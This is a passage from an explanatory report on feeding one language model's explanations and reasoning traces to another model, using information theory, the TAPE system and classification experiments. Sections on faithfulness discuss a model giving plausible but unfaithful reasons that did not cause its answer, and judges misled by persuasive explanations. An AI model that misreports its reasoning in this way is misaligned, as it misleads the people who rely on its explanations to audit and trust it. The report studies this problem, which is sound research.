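# Language-model explanations as input to other models: what they convey and how reliable they are

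## What does it mean to pass one model's explanation to another?

A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write more of it in reply to a prompt. Ask one a question and it answers; ask it why, and it writes out reasons in ordinary sentences. Normally a person reads those reasons. A second model can read them as well, and may use them to answer the same question, to learn the task, to judge whether the answer is right, or to work out how the first model behaves. The model that writes the explanation is the *explainer*, and the model that reads it or trains on it is the *receiver*. (Research papers have many other names for the pair, among them teacher and student, or reference model and predictor.)

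"Explanation" is a loose term in machine learning. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) uses a working description, the kind of thing a person would write when asked why a particular input has a particular label. In this report, an explanation is free text that gives reasons for an answer. This includes the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers.

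An invented patient note makes a convenient example:

> Woman, 67, fever for two days. Blood pressure 86/50, pulse 118, CRT 5 s. Little urine since morning, confused. Moved to intensive care at 14:00.

CRT (capillary refill time) is how long colour takes to return to the skin after a firm press; five seconds is slow. The explainer is asked whether this woman is in shock, meaning that her circulation no longer supplies her tissues with enough oxygen. It answers yes and adds: "Her blood pressure is low, her pulse is fast, and the confusion and lack of urine suggest that her organs are getting too little blood." A doctor would probably agree. *ESICM guidelines on circulatory shock and hemodynamic monitoring 2025* (Monnet, Messina and colleagues, 2025) lists low blood pressure, a fast pulse and signs of poor blood supply, such as reduced urine and an altered mental state, as the typical features.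 The explanation then goes to a receiver.

### From human explanations to generated ones

Researchers first got their explanations from people. The best-known collection is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds explanations to an existing corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdsourced workers saw the pair and its label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote down why the label held. For example, one pair describes an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the worker explained that holding a stick requires hands. About 6,300 workers contributed, producing one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. The researchers estimated that 9.6% of explanations were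 wrong overall, and nearly 20% for pairs where the first sentence implies the second, partly because workers often gave only one piece of the reason.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists 65 datasets with explanations of some kind, nearly all of them produced by human annotators. By then, language models had already begun to write explanations too. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life, trained the early language model GPT to write similar ones, and passed GPT's explanations to a second model, BERT, which picked the answer. BERT's accuracy on the development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. GPT was the explainer and BERT the receiver, but GPT still needed thousands of human examples to imitate. Later explainers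 need few or none. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) prompted four ready-made models with either four human-written examples or none.

### Where the explanation enters

The most direct way to use an explanation is to add it to the receiver's input. The receiver gets the patient note with the explanation attached and predicts whether the woman is in shock. Dhaini and colleagues appended explanations to sentence pairs from e-SNLI and to 750 health claims, which the receiver then had to classify. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, go further by replacing the receiver's own reasoning with another model's trace. Their receivers normally reason at length before answering, but here they answer as though the trace were their own reasoning. Some of the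 test material resembles the shock example, with patient notes that each come with a question whose answer is a clinical value.

An explanation can also serve as training text. The receiver then learns from explanations of thousands of old notes and has to manage without them on new ones. Hase and Bansal give a compact way to see the options. Training looks for parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that are probable in light of the inputs X and the labels Y:

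p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

An explanation may be added to the input X, where the receiver reads it, or to the output Y, so that the receiver learns to produce it along with the answer. It may also shape the prior p(θ), which expresses what sort of model the designer favours before looking at the data. For instance, a designer who has read that urine output matters in shock could push the receiver to give it weight. An explanation in X has to be available for every new patient, while the other two kinds are used before the patient arrives.

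In a third arrangement, the receiver is a judge that sees the note, the explainer's answer and the explanation, and decides whether to accept the answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the judge an image, a question about it and a candidate answer, and the judge picks one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They keep the answer fixed and change only the explanation, so any change in the verdicts comes from the explanation.

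Finally, the receiver may treat the text as a description of the explainer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two heart patients whose records differ only in age. The explainer gives different answers for them, so age must have affected its answers, and a good explanation of one answer should let a receiver predict the other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's activations, which are lists of numbers it computes partway through processing a text. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from the words alone. The pair is called a *natural language autoencoder*. The word "explanation" is used somewhat loosely here, since the text describes a state and need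 not give reasons for any answer.

### Before the answer, after it, or with it in view

An explainer can reason about the patient and then say yes, or say yes and then justify it. Rajani and colleagues call the first *reasoning* and the second *rationalization*. The order matters because a model writes its answer with access to the text it has already written, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first. The order alone does not show whether it did.

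Camburu and colleagues tried both orders on e-SNLI. A system that chose the label first got 83.96% of labels right, and about 35% of its explanations for correct labels were themselves correct. A system in which one network wrote an explanation and another chose a label from that explanation alone got 81.71% of labels right, and 64% of its explanations were correct. Not all of that improvement came from the order, because the researchers had tuned the label-first system only for labels and the 64% came from a better architecture. With a simpler architecture, 50% of the explain-first system's explanations were correct. Explanations written before and after an answer can also read much alike. When Cai and colleagues had three models score explanations for persuasive rhetoric on a five-point scale, reasoning traces averaged 1.51 and after-the-fact justifications 1.52.

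It also matters whether the writer knew the *correct* answer. An explainer that justifies its own answer may be justifying a wrong one. We can give the explainer the true diagnosis for an old patient note, but not for a patient who has just arrived. The people who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI and in Rajani and colleagues' dataset all knew the correct answer, which makes their explanations more helpful to a model. BERT reached 89.8% when it had the human explanations from Rajani and colleagues' dataset during training and testing, and 72.6% with explanations that GPT wrote without the answer. Rajani and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair. The human explanations often give the answer away, a problem known as *label leakage*. The correct answer appears in 58% of the explanations in Rajani and colleagues' dataset, and in e-SNLI a classifier that sees only the explanation recovers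 the label 96.83% of the time.

A correct answer does not always make an explanation better training text. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), which is about training smaller models on the traces of larger ones, cites controlled experiments by Lee and colleagues in which explanations written around a known correct answer could make the training worse.

### Useful, plausible, faithful

An explanation is *useful* if it helps the receiver do its task better. It is *plausible* if it sounds convincing, whether or not it is true. It is *faithful* if it reports what caused the explainer's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) make the same distinction for language models that explain themselves in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*. Plausibility depends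 on the reader. Technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader even when a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

Suppose the explainer answered yes almost entirely because of the last line of the note. It has learned to answer yes whenever a patient goes to intensive care, which is unreliable because most patients there are not in shock.

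In that case, the sentence about blood pressure, pulse, confusion and urine is only plausible. Every claim in it is true of the patient, but it is unfaithful because none of those claims affected the answer. It also doesn't help a receiver that has the same numbers in the note and can already interpret them.

The explainer might instead have written, "She was moved to intensive care, so she is in shock." That explanation is faithful, but no doctor would accept it as a reason, and it doesn't help a receiver diagnose the patient. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee a right answer either, since, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a model can faithfully describe the reasoning behind a mistake.

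An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, though the examples are more contrived. The explainer could write, "CRT 5 s means that colour took five seconds to return to her skin, which is a sign of strong kidneys, so she is in shock." This reasoning is nonsense, and the explainer's answer still depended on intensive care. But a small receiver that could not interpret "CRT" can now interpret the number, and may get the case right because of it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar hypothetical system, which highlights random words of the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model decided. Better performance by the user is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, whether the user is a person or another model.

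Text used to train a model doesn't have to be easy for people to read, either. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), people rated several kinds of trace that researchers had used to train models, and found those from the reasoning model R1 the hardest to follow and the most tiring. Such ratings are some evidence of how plausible a trace seems to people, but they don't show what a receiving model learns from it.

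Usefulness is easy to measure in principle, by running the receiver with and without the explanation. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because nobody can watch the model make its decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can change from one task or model to the next.

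Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems right for someone auditing the explainer, but too strong for a receiver that only needs a fact from the explanation, such as what CRT stands for.

### The truth about the patient and the behaviour of the explainer

The sentence about intensive care was useless for diagnosis, but it would be about the best help the receiver could get if its task were to predict what the explainer will say about the next patient. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalize the difference between these two tasks for human readers. Let f(x) be the truth about note x (shock or no shock) and g(x) the explainer's answer. They add an error indicator z(x), which is 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree.

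If the same woman, with the same measurements, were on the ordinary ward, she would still be in shock, so f would still be yes. Without the intensive care cue, the explainer would say no, so g would change. A receiver that believed the explanation about blood pressure would get f right and g wrong. One that read the explanation about intensive care would get g right, but would get f wrong if it adopted the rule itself. A judge tries to determine z. For a yes-or-no question, this is equivalent to determining f, because a judge that sees the explainer's answer and knows it is wrong also knows the right one.

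Chen and colleagues argue that most explanations derive from g. Such an explanation can improve the reader's understanding of g, but not of f or z unless we assume the reader already knows something about the task. They wrote about people, but a receiving model's medical knowledge could plausibly serve the same purpose. The result also does not rule out free text that adds facts from outside the note, such as the meaning of CRT, since these facts are about medicine rather than g.

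Experiments compare the receiver's answer with different targets. Dhaini and colleagues compare it with the correct label, which is f. Mayne and colleagues compare it with the answer the explainer went on to give, right or wrong, which is g. Pal and colleagues measure accuracy and also how often five models give the same answer after reading the same trace. On the patient notes, shared traces raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%, even though the researchers had first used another model to remove explicit statements of the answer. Some of the new agreement was on wrong answers, and accuracy did not always rise. The five models averaged 29% without any trace, 39% with traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 23% with traces from the smallest of the five.

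## How can an explanation add anything if it was written from the same input?

Suppose the explainer and the receiver both have the patient note. The explainer works from the note alone, so its explanation cannot reveal anything about the woman that the note leaves out. A theorem in information theory shows that such an explanation adds nothing for a reader with unlimited knowledge and computing power. No receiver has either, so an explanation can still help.

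### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If Y is the label (shock or no shock), its *entropy* is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible labels. When half of all patients are in shock, the entropy is 1 bit. When nine in ten are, it falls to about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "shock" is usually right. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the note X, and the *mutual information* I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the amount that the note removes. For a reader who already has the note, the explanation E adds

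I(Y; E | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, E)

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the explanation E depends on the note X and on sampling noise. The noise is unrelated to the patient's circulation. Once we know the note, the explanation therefore does not change the probability of shock: p(y | x, e) = p(y | x), so I(Y; E | X) = 0.

The same fact limits an explanation that a receiver reads without the note. We can split the information that the note and the explanation jointly carry about Y in two ways:

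I(Y; X) + I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(Y; X | E)

Since I(Y; E | X) is zero and I(Y; X | E) cannot be negative, I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; X). This is the *data processing inequality*, which means that processing data cannot increase what an ideal reader can learn from it about something else.

The explainer's medical knowledge doesn't change this result. A fact such as "slow capillary refill is a sign of poor circulation" is the same for every patient, and entropy only measures what varies. The calculation also assumes a reader who already knows the exact probability of shock for every possible note, so general medical facts would not improve that reader's predictions. The result does require that the explainer has no other source of information about this patient. An explainer that has seen the correct answer, or was trained on this case, can add new information.

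Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to messages between language models. The idea behind their proof is that a reader with the full context C could write the message M itself and then use whatever rule the reader of M would have used, so its lowest achievable error is no higher than that of M's reader. They also tested this by comparing one model working alone with several working together, giving both setups the same number of tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning. On questions that require several facts, the single model was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. With 500 tokens, for example, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 38.3% of one set of questions correctly when it worked alone, and 33.2% when a planner split up each question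 and the steps passed messages along.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument assumes "perfect context utilization", meaning that the model extracts as much from a long context as from a short one. Tran and Kiela also discuss what happens when this assumption fails. If a model effectively uses only a degraded version of C, the inequality still compares M with C, so it no longer guarantees that the degraded version is better than M. Their experiment also held computation equal, whereas an explainer normally does extra computation for the receiver and is often the larger model. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that dividing one model's computation helps, but a weaker reason to doubt that explanations do.

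The same question arises in decision theory. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an ideal agent who has the input and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Anyone who offers an explanation therefore assumes a reader who falls short of this ideal. The paper describes one such reader who perceives a noisy version of the input, and who benefits if the explanation is easier to connect with the truth than the input is. It also describes a reader who has the right beliefs but does not always choose the best action.

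An explanation can also improve a reader's score for reasons that have little to do with its content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered to a classifier's predictions raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Perhaps the highlights made people read more carefully. A better score with an explanation than without one therefore does not by itself show that the reader learned something from it.

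### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an encrypted message intercepted from an enemy. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans. But the plain text is far more useful to any real reader, whose computation is limited. The paper therefore measures information relative to a limited set of prediction rules.

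They call this set a *predictive family*, V. Each rule f in V takes some input x and returns a probability for every label, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to label y. For our purposes, V could be all the classifiers we can get by adjusting the parameters of one small language model. The definition has one technical requirement, that a rule in V may always ignore its input. The *conditional V-entropy* is then

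H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], taken over all f in V

The quantity in brackets is a penalty for the probability that f gives to the true label. It is 0 if f was certain of the true label and 1 bit if f gave it 50%. E[…] averages the penalty over cases, and "inf" means the lowest average that rules in V can reach or approach. *Usable information*, or V-information, is the drop in this entropy:

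I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, these formulas reduce to Shannon's entropy and mutual information. If V is restricted, processing the input can increase the usable information. For example, if t is the decryption procedure and V contains ordinary language-processing models, I_V(X → Y) is close to zero, but I_V(t(X) → Y) is well above zero.

Xu and colleagues also give a less extreme example, with videos of moving digits. When the digits move deterministically, every pair of frames has the same Shannon mutual information, so it can't help put shuffled frames in order. When V is restricted to a particular image model, frames close in time are more informative about each other, and the researchers could recover the order of frames less than nine apart.

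We still need to ask what the explanation adds to the note. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the conditional version, which for our case is

I_V(E → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, E)

The receiver should have the note in both terms. "Five seconds is slow" predicts very little by itself, so it would look worthless if compared alone with the full note, although it may be exactly what the receiver lacks. Hewitt and colleagues faced a similar problem with grammar. A representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous looks worse than the bare word, because most words are not ambiguous.

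Xu and colleagues describe this as "invalidating" the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say instead that nothing violates the inequality, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The second description seems better, because the inequality still holds for Shannon information, and usable information is a different quantity.

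### The patient note in bits

Suppose the best sign of shock in our notes is a pulse higher than the upper blood pressure figure, as in 118 against 86. (The numbers from here on are invented.) The receiver is a small model that recognizes words like "confused" but cannot compare two numbers. With the note alone, its best predictions are 68% confident and right 68% of the time, for an average penalty of about 0.9 bits. The explainer writes, "Her pulse is higher than her blood pressure." With this sentence, the receiver can be 92% confident and right 92% of the time, which lowers the average penalty to about 0.4 bits. Therefore I_V(E → Y | X) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 bits.

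| Reader | Note alone | Note and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small receiver | 0.9 bits | 0.4 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Larger receiver that can compare numbers | 0.4 bits | 0.4 bits | 0 |
| Ideal reader | 0.3 bits | 0.3 bits | 0 |

The ideal reader keeps 0.3 bits of uncertainty because the note does not settle every case. It gains nothing from the explanation, as the inequality requires. The larger receiver gains nothing either, because it can make the comparison itself. Only the small receiver benefits, because the explainer has done a computation that the small receiver could not do. How informative an explanation is therefore depends on the reader, so a single number for "the quality of the explanation" would not make much sense.

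An explanation can supply missing knowledge as well as missing computation. *Harnessing Explanations* (He, Bresson and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that had to sort a paper about diabetes in mice by type of diabetes. The classifier wrongly chose experimentally induced diabetes when it used the title and abstract, but correctly chose type 2 when it used a language model's explanation. The explanation included the fact that certain strains of mice are standard models of type 2 diabetes, which the abstract at most implied. This is a single case that the researchers picked out.

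Nobody can search all of V, so researchers estimate usable information by training models. Zhang and colleagues train one copy of a model with the input and another with an empty input, then compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the correct labels of new examples. For SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs to which e-SNLI adds explanations, T5-base extracted 0.969 bits from the full pairs and 0.289 bits from just the words that the two sentences share. To measure what an explanation adds, one would train one copy on notes alone and another on notes with explanations.

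The true value of I_V(E → Y | X) is never negative, because a well-chosen rule can always ignore an unhelpful explanation. Explanations can still do harm when the receiver has not been trained on them. Such a receiver is a single fixed rule, not a family of rules to choose from, and it may well follow an explanation that it should ignore.

### A theorem about explanations from language models

He and colleagues also offer a theorem about when explanations help. Their system, TAPE, has a large language model classify documents and explain its choices, and a smaller model turns the text into features for a classifier. The theorem concerns *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which models represent a text. Let Z be the receiver's embedding of the input, Z_L the explainer's embedding, and y the label. There are two conditions:

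- Fidelity: H(Z_L | E) = ε. Someone who reads the explanation has only ε bits of uncertainty left about the explainer's embedding.
- Non-redundancy: H(y | Z, Z_L) = H(y | Z) − ε′, with ε′ greater than ε. Adding the explainer's embedding to the receiver's would remove ε′ bits of uncertainty about the label.

If both hold, then H(y | Z, E) < H(y | Z), so the explanation adds information to the receiver's embedding. The proof is short:

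H(y | Z, E) ≤ H(y, Z_L | Z, E)
= H(Z_L | Z, E) + H(y | Z, E, Z_L)
≤ H(Z_L | E) + H(y | Z, Z_L) = ε + H(y | Z) − ε′ < H(y | Z)

The first line holds because we are at least as uncertain about two unknowns together as about either one alone. The second is the chain rule, which splits the joint uncertainty into the uncertainty about Z_L and the uncertainty about y that remains once Z_L is known. The third holds because taking away information cannot reduce the reader's uncertainty.

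Describing the explainer's state in text loses at most ε bits, and the state provides ε′ bits, so there is a net gain. The idea is sensible, but its conditions are much harder to satisfy than they look. A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so ε′ is at most 1 and ε must be smaller still. The explanation must therefore leave less than 1 bit of uncertainty about the explainer's entire embedding. An explanation such as "Her blood pressure is low and her pulse is fast" fits thousands of notes. If 16 equally likely notes with different embeddings fit a typical explanation, ε is 4 bits.

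The theorem also requires the receiver's embedding, Z, to have lost information about the label. It conditions on Z rather than on the input X because Z_L comes from X and would add nothing to it. But two different notes almost never produce exactly the same embedding. If each note has its own embedding, an ideal reader could recover X from Z, and then ε′ is zero. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point about representations in general, noting that replacing every sentence with its own serial number preserves all the mutual information. The receiver's embedding actually lacks information in usable form, which Shannon entropy does not measure.

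The first line of the proof also requires discrete variables. Differential entropy, the version for continuous variables, can be negative, so adding a variable may lower the joint entropy. We can treat embeddings as discrete because computers store numbers with limited precision, but the problem that embeddings identify their inputs remains.

If we rewrite the theorem with V-entropy, its proof no longer works. Suppose the explainer's "explanation" is an encrypted copy of its embedding. Fidelity is perfect, since an ideal reader could decrypt the copy, but the receiver cannot use it.

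The requirement to recover the whole embedding is easier to fix. The proof doesn't depend on Z_L being an embedding, so we can replace it with any discrete variable W, such as whether the explainer judged the pulse to be higher than the blood pressure. An explanation that states this judgement leaves no uncertainty about W, so it helps an ideal reader of Z whenever knowing W would help. This version is more plausible, but the problem with Z remains.

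Finally, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An explanation may reveal almost nothing about the explainer's state and still contain the one fact the receiver needs, as the sentence about capillary refill and strong kidneys in the previous section does. Fidelity in this theorem is also not quite the same as faithfulness. An explanation could determine the embedding without identifying which part of it drove the answer, and a truthful sentence about the one thing that drove the answer would leave most of the embedding unknown.

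*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses "fidelity" in another sense, to mean closeness to the true pattern in the data. In the notation of the previous section, this is fidelity to f, the truth about the patient, and not to g, the explainer's behaviour. The paper's theorem bounds how much worse a model guided by the explanation can be than the best possible model, and the bound shrinks to zero as the explanation approaches the truth.

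### When receivers can learn from explanations

Usable information is defined using the best rule in V, but a real receiver has to learn its rule from a limited number of examples. Explanations can make this easier. Hase and Bansal studied this with an artificial task in which each example is a row of 20 integers. The first integer, the index, stands for four hidden numbers, and the second determines which two of them to count. For instance, index 962 stands for 80, 40, 17 and 27, and if the second integer is 1, the label depends on whether the row has more 80s than 40s. An explanation gives the index and its four numbers.

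The receiver was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with 5,000 training rows and 500 different indexes. It did not get an explanation for the row in front of it. Instead, a second model retrieved explanations of similar training rows, and the prediction was an average over the k most relevant ones:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) p(e | x)

Accuracy was below 65% without explanations and above 98% with them. Training on ten times as many rows without explanations raised it only to 87%. When there were only a few indexes, and therefore many rows for each, RoBERTa learned what to count without explanations and was as accurate as it was with them.

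RoBERTa could in principle have memorized the four numbers for every index. Its predictive family therefore probably contains a rule that doesn't need the explanations, so by the strict definition of V-information, the explanations add almost no usable information. They helped because RoBERTa couldn't find that rule from only 5,000 rows. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that V-information does not measure how many examples a model needs.

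In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure closer to learning, *epiplexity*, which is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between a model's error curve during training and the curve's final level. They mention AlphaZero, which learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules and its own practice games. By Shannon's measure it gained almost no information, which seems absurd. Epiplexity may suit explanations used as training text, but it is not tied to any particular task, so a high value does not guarantee better diagnoses.

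Hase and Bansal list six conditions for learning from retrieved explanations. Most basically, the model must be able to infer something relevant more easily from the input and the explanation together than from the input alone. The new case must also share an easily computed feature with the right explanations. When the researchers removed the index from the rows, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. Explanations of old cases must be relevant to new ones, and the receiving model must be able to work out how to interpret them. When an explanation consisted of only the two numbers to count, accuracy unexpectedly stayed around 75%, apparently because nothing showed RoBERTa that these were instructions rather than two more integers in the row. The other two conditions are that the classifier and the retrieval model each work reasonably well before the other starts to learn from it.

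They then tried e-SNLI, SemEval and TACRED, three real datasets with human explanations. The task in SemEval and TACRED is to name the relation between two things in a sentence. Retrieved explanations changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Doubling the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples, without explanations, raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

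This negative result is real but limited. SemEval had only 203 explanations and TACRED 169, though both had thousands of training examples. The margins of error are also consistent with a gain of about one point on the full e-SNLI data and nearly three on SemEval. Hase and Bansal could not tell which of the six conditions had failed. They expected models to need explanations less as they stored more knowledge, but also to get better at interpreting them.

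Most importantly, their receiver only had explanations of other cases, because the researchers withheld each case's own explanation to avoid label leakage. A language model can write a new explanation for every patient without knowing the diagnosis, so there is no need to retrieve any. The explanation then only has to be understandable to the receiver and make the answer easier to infer.

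## Do classifiers improve when they read a language model's explanations?

Small models trained on explanations usually classify more accurately with them, by a fraction of a point to nearly 20 points. Larger models that haven't been trained on explanations often do worse when one is added to the prompt. The size of the gain also depends on the classifier used for comparison, because an explanation can seem valuable when that classifier is weak but add very little to a better one.

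### How TAPE works

TAPE, which He and colleagues built in 2023, is a good example because it separates the original text, the explanation and the explainer's answer, so we can see what each contributes. The models it uses are now old. Its main test uses ogbn-arxiv, a dataset of 169,343 computer science papers from the preprint site arXiv and about 1.2 million citations between them. The task is to assign each paper to one of 40 subject areas, such as computer vision.

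1. GPT-3.5, the explainer, reads a paper's title and abstract, lists the five likeliest subject areas in order, and gives its reasons. It does not see the correct label and gets no training for the task.
2. Two copies of DeBERTa, a language model small enough for a university lab to train, turn text into embeddings. One copy reads the title and abstract, and the other reads only the explanation. Both first learn to predict the correct labels of a set of training papers. The ranked list doesn't need a language model, since a simple numerical code can record which subject areas it contains and in what order.
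3. Three graph neural networks make the predictions. A network of this kind classifies a paper from the paper's own features and those of the papers linked to it by citations. One network trains on the title and abstract, one on the explanation and one on the ranked list. Each gives a probability for every subject area, and TAPE averages the three.

DeBERTa serves as an intermediate step because GPT-3.5 was available only as an online service that returned text, so He et al. could not train it or see its embeddings. But DeBERTa has to be trained to process the explanations. When they used it without training it on the task, the accuracy of one graph network fell from 75% to 42%.

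The explanations themselves were cheap. He and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 could process the whole dataset for about $128 in nine hours.

### Better features or just different ones?

He et al. tested each source of features by itself, with three graph network designs. The table gives the percentage of test papers each version classified correctly.

| Features | GCN | GraphSAGE | RevGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
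| Title and abstract | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| Explanation | 74.6 | 75.4 | 75.3 |
| Ranked list | 74.0 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Average of all three | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.5 |

With RevGAT, the explanation beat the title and abstract by about a quarter of a point, which is less than the variation between training runs, so the explanations were not better features than the original text. But the average of all three was more than two points better than any one of them, which can happen only when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose one network reads our patient note and gives shock a probability of 45%, while another reads the explanation and gives it 75%. The average is 60%, so the combined answer is right. For another patient, the network that reads the note may correct a mistake by the one that reads the explanation.

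The mistakes may differ because the explanation supplies knowledge that DeBERTa lacks, as in the case of the diabetic mice in the previous section, or only because it is a second noisy version of the same information. Averaging several networks often helps even when they read the same text and differ only in their random starting points. He et al. did not average three networks trained on titles and abstracts, so we can't tell how much of the two points that would have produced.

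The ablation tests removed one source at a time. Without the explanation, RevGAT's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%, GraphSAGE's from 76.7% to 75.3%, and GCN's by only 0.1 points. These tests kept the ranked list, so the system still received the explainer's answer. The drop therefore measures roughly what the reasons add to the answer, which is 0.6 points for RevGAT.

Using a better model to encode the original text can make up most of the difference. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2023) combined RevGAT with embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a small model for comparing texts. They used only titles and abstracts, did not train Sentence-BERT on the task, and also reached 76.9%.

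### Papers that the explainer had never seen

GPT-3.5 may have been trained on many of the papers in ogbn-arxiv, and perhaps on their subject areas too. He et al. therefore collected 46,198 papers from January to September 2023, well after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. GPT-3.5 alone classified 73.6% of these correctly, almost exactly the same share as for the older papers, and TAPE classified 84.2% correctly.

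The first number is good evidence that GPT-3.5 was not simply remembering labels. Chen, Mao and colleagues also found that TAPE's prompt, which asks for an "arXiv CS sub-category", worked about equally well on papers from after 2023. (On a sample of older papers, this wording gave 74.5%, against 48.5% when they used only the site's codes for the subject areas.)

The gap between 73.6% and 84.2% is harder to interpret. TAPE was trained on the correct labels of 60% of the new papers, while GPT-3.5 was given none, so a large part of the gap may come from these labels rather than the explanations. The citations mattered little, since an ordinary classifier that used the same three kinds of features but no citations reached 83.9%. Running TAPE on the new papers without explanations would show how much the explanations contribute, but He and colleagues removed them only on ogbn-arxiv.

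TAPE still reached 84.1% accuracy on the new papers when GPT-3.5 was replaced with Llama 2 13B, a much weaker explainer that classified only 44.5% of them correctly. Perhaps an explainer that is usually wrong can still write something useful about a paper, or the title, abstract and training labels may account for nearly all of TAPE's accuracy. The results on ogbn-arxiv somewhat favour the second explanation, because TAPE with Llama 2 scored 76.2% there, less than Sentence-BERT and RevGAT achieved without any explainer.

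### Knowledge, answers and scarce labels

Chen, Mao and colleagues also took TAPE apart on two smaller collections. Cora has 2,708 papers on machine learning in seven categories, and PubMed has 19,717 papers on three types of diabetes. They trained the graph networks either with 20 labelled papers per category or with 60% of all papers. As an alternative to explanations, they asked ChatGPT to list the technical terms in each paper and describe them, without classifying the paper. These are their results, in percent, for GCN with a ready-made embedding model called e5-large:

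| Features | Cora, 20 per category | Cora, 60% | PubMed, 20 per category | PubMed, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 82.6 | 90.5 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| With explanation | 83.4 | 90.7 | 87.4 | 92.6 |
| With descriptions of terms | 84.6 | 91.1 | 82.9 | 90.4 |

On Cora, the descriptions of terms helped more than the explanations, though neither helped much. On PubMed, the explanations added three to five points and the descriptions less than one. Chen, Mao and colleagues point out that the explanations still contain ChatGPT's predictions after the ranked list is removed. ChatGPT was right about 91% of the time on samples from PubMed and 67% on samples from Cora. The explanations thus helped more on the dataset where ChatGPT was more accurate, which suggests that much of the gain on PubMed came from the predictions they contained.

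If explanations help because they reveal ChatGPT's answer, it would be simpler to give the classifier the answer. On PubMed, the predictions do seem more useful than the explanations. With 20 labelled papers per category, GCN with explanations reached 87.4%, below ChatGPT's 91%. An ordinary classifier that saw only ChatGPT's predictions reached 93.3%. Chen, Mao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that TAPE's success comes mainly from its explanations, because these are more reliable across datasets. Their conclusion is fair for Cora, where GCN scored only 52.8% from the predictions alone.

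The largest gain came when DeBERTa had few labels to learn from. With 20 papers per category, DeBERTa's features gave 59.2% on Cora when it read titles and abstracts, and 79.5% when it read explanations. But e5-large got 82.6% from titles and abstracts with no training on the task, which suggests that the explanations had mostly compensated for DeBERTa having too few examples to learn from. They may still be useful in a field that has no good ready-made model.

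### Trained and prompted receivers

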